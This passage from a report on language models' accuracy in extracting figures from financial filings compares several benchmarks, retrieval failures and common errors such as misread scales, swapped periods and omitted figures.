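| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Fin-R1, a model trained for finance | 57.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Human experts | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |

Average accuracy fell by 18.6 percentage points on comparisons between companies and by 14.4 on questions across years, though the paper's abstract lists the two drops in the opposite order. Models differed widely. Fin-R1 did best on single passages but almost completely failed on comparisons, while GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed.

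Part of the average drop comes from empty or off-topic replies rather than misread numbers. Such replies rose from 1% on single passages to 23% on comparisons between companies. The comparisons need more than five passages on average, each about 2,650 words long, and some of the models may have been unable to handle that much text.

GPT-5's accuracy stayed level, but its share of answers with factual errors rose from 15% on single passages to 29% on comparisons and 24% across years. The extra errors did not lower its accuracy because fewer of its answers were correct but incomplete, and those also earn no credit. Many of the questions ask for explanations, so a low score does not mean that a model misread most of the figures.

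One example shows the kind of period error that Nandula found. A model had to describe how a percentage of revenue changed. It found the right values, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years and reported an increase instead of a decrease. A scorer that checked only whether both numbers appeared in the answer would have marked it correct.

### When the search misses the evidence

Spörer's Financial Touchstone tests models on whatever passages a search system finds. For each question, all twenty models received the same five passages. Most of the models were released in 2025 and early 2026.

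Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, 88.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 86.7% and Kimi K2.6 with 83.5%. GPT-4o was last with 69.2%. These scores leave out the 575 questions for which the passages lacked some of the information needed. Claude Opus 4.6 answered only 12–13% of those correctly, so a user of the whole system would experience an accuracy of about 74%, its score on all the questions.

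Spörer attributes 48.9% of the 20,682 failures to retrieval. The twenty models failed 88% of the time on the 575 questions, which make up 19% of the test. That gives about 10,120 failures, or 48.9% of the total, so the figure seems to include every failure on those questions, even where a model would also have misread the right passage. It is best read as an upper limit on the share of failures that better retrieval could prevent.

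Models misread passages far more often than they invented claims. Spörer classifies 44.7% of failures as errors by the model, such as taking a number from the wrong row or year, and 9.1% as hallucinations, or claims the passages do not support. Some failures fall into both groups.

*Fin-RATE* found that retrieval caused even more problems. No model exceeded 27% accuracy on any type of question when it had to rely on retrieved passages. For 57.6% of questions about several companies, the search missed at least one company, which made a proper comparison impossible.

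The best search method depended on the question. For questions spanning several years, a keyword search found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a search by meaning. For questions about several companies, the search by meaning found evidence on them 23.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the keyword search. Combining the two did worse than either alone, because their results barely overlapped and the combined ranking mixed good passages from one with poor passages from the other.

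Models also make errors when a search system retrieves tagged facts for them. In Du and Tang's experiment, the models were right 82.4% of the time when a search selected the XBRL facts, compared with 94.2% when they received all of them. The search found everything needed for 97.7% of questions. The main difference was that the models declined to answer 10.7% of the time. The right figure may have been harder to recognise with fewer facts around it.

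### Which items are hardest

Accuracy also varies with the kind of item, even when the right page is available. The table gives results from Filing-Evidence without retries or reasoning. The averages cover all ten models, and each row is based on 125 questions.

| Question about | Average | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current figures in the main statements | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| A single quarter or the year to date | 72% | 96% | 70% |
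| Earlier figures in the main statements | 67% | 93% | 83% |
| Tables in the notes | 67% | 88% | 81% |
| Units and per-share amounts | 50% | 79% | 64% |
| Business segments | 46% | 71% | 53% |
| Numbers in sentences | 41% | 58% | 73% |

A test limited to current revenue, profit and assets would make these models look much more reliable than they are on the rest of a filing. It could also change their ranking. Qwen3.5-9B is the most accurate overall, but gpt-oss-20b leads by 15 percentage points on numbers in sentences.

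People also find segments difficult, sometimes including the person who writes the answer key. Only two of Spörer's twenty models were marked correct on a question about Unilever's business segments in its 2021 report. The answer key lists five areas that Unilever had chosen for growth, such as skin care and plant-based foods. The report also names three formal reporting segments: Beauty & Personal Care, Foods & Refreshment and Home Care. Spörer counts answers that confused the growth areas with the reporting segments as model errors, but an accountant asked for Unilever's business segments would probably name the three reporting segments.

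Indian reports also caused problems. Twelve of the twenty models gave the right 2022 revenue for Tata Consultancy Services, which reports in crore. Only two gave the right revenue growth for Bajaj Finance in 2023, and six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, invented a figure. Spörer suggests that Chinese models may have an advantage on some reports from outside the US, because several got the Tata question right while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did not. This is possible, but one question is little evidence for it.

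Nair and Shraga found similar variation in passages from American 10-Ks. They tested older open models and used an F1 score, which combines the share of extracted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the model finds. An answer counted as right only if it gave the correct year and amount and correctly stated whether the amount applied to the whole group. The best score was 83% for cash, which usually appears in a table, but 42% for credit facilities, which companies describe in long legal paragraphs. There were only 47 passages for cash and 100 for each of the other items, so small differences between models mean little.

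More detailed instructions did not always help. When Nair and Shraga told Llama-3 8B to ignore unused borrowing capacity, its score for short-term debt fell from 40% to 31%. A larger share of its answers were right (52%, up from 44%), but it found only 23% of the correct figures, down from 37%. They attribute the lower score to conflicting rules that overloaded a small model. A simpler explanation is that the added rules made the model too cautious, but their results do not show which explanation is right.

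### Errors that recur across tests

Scale errors made up 45% of all errors with plain text in the 5,000-report study. In Filing-Evidence, scale and unit errors together made up more than half of the accepted wrong answers. Scale errors almost disappeared when the input gave full amounts, so a tester who supplies XBRL data will miss one of the most common mistakes people encounter when they upload an ordinary report.

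Period errors appear in more varied settings: across the columns of one table, across statements from several years, and in descriptions of a trend. Writing amounts out in full does not prevent them. Stating the period next to each number helps, but most readers of annual reports have to rely on column headings.

Models rarely invent figures when the answer is on the page, but they do so more often when it isn't. On the 125 Filing-Evidence questions with no answer in the supplied pages, the models correctly replied "not found" between 78% and 100% of the time. Of the ten models' 1,250 replies to these questions, 73 (6%) gave a figure that passed every check. In these replies, the model had found a real number on a real line, but it did not answer the question.

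Models also often leave figures out, which a test that asks for one figure at a time cannot detect. Financial Datasets' *We tested 6 LLMs on SEC filing extraction*, an undated test by a data vendor, had models extract many figures from earnings releases, the announcements in which companies first publish their results. GPT-5.4 at a medium reasoning setting was 97.2% accurate on the figures it extracted but found only 73% of them. Qian and colleagues also found high accuracy but missing figures in multilingual reports.

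Anthropic's Opus model was the most accurate in the vendor's test, scoring 98.9% without extended reasoning and 99.3% with it. It also found earlier-year figures that every other model had missed. These scores are much higher than those in the 5,000-report study, probably because the models are newer, though it may also help that earnings releases are shorter than annual reports. None of the reading tests above includes Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current public model, so their error rates probably overstate how often the best models now misread a clearly printed figure.

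### Why analyst tasks give lower scores

On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score in Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, with 69.47%, and GPT-6.2 Astra was 27th with 60.75%. The top score does not mean that the best model misreads three figures in ten.

In Filing-Evidence, a model reads three pages and returns one number. An analyst task can require an agent to find several filings, decide which figures matter, extract them, choose a method and write up the result. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 518,000 tokens and three and a half minutes per analyst task, while second-placed Gemini 4 Neon averaged 2.25 million tokens and more than 20 minutes.

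Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a task needed ten figures and an agent read each one correctly 96.4% of the time, it would get all ten right on

$$0.964^{10}=69.3\%$$

of tasks, even if it made no other mistakes. Real tasks vary in length and agents can correct some of their errors, so the calculation does not reveal how well Claude Fable 5.2 reads. It does show that a score of 69% on analyst tasks is compatible with an accuracy of well over 90% on single figures.

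The ranking may also reflect abilities other than reading. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 67.54% at $0.18 per task, less than two points below Claude Fable 5.2, which cost $4.83. The two may read figures equally well, or one may be better at reading and the other at searching. To find out, a tester would have to give both models the right pages and ask for the individual figures.
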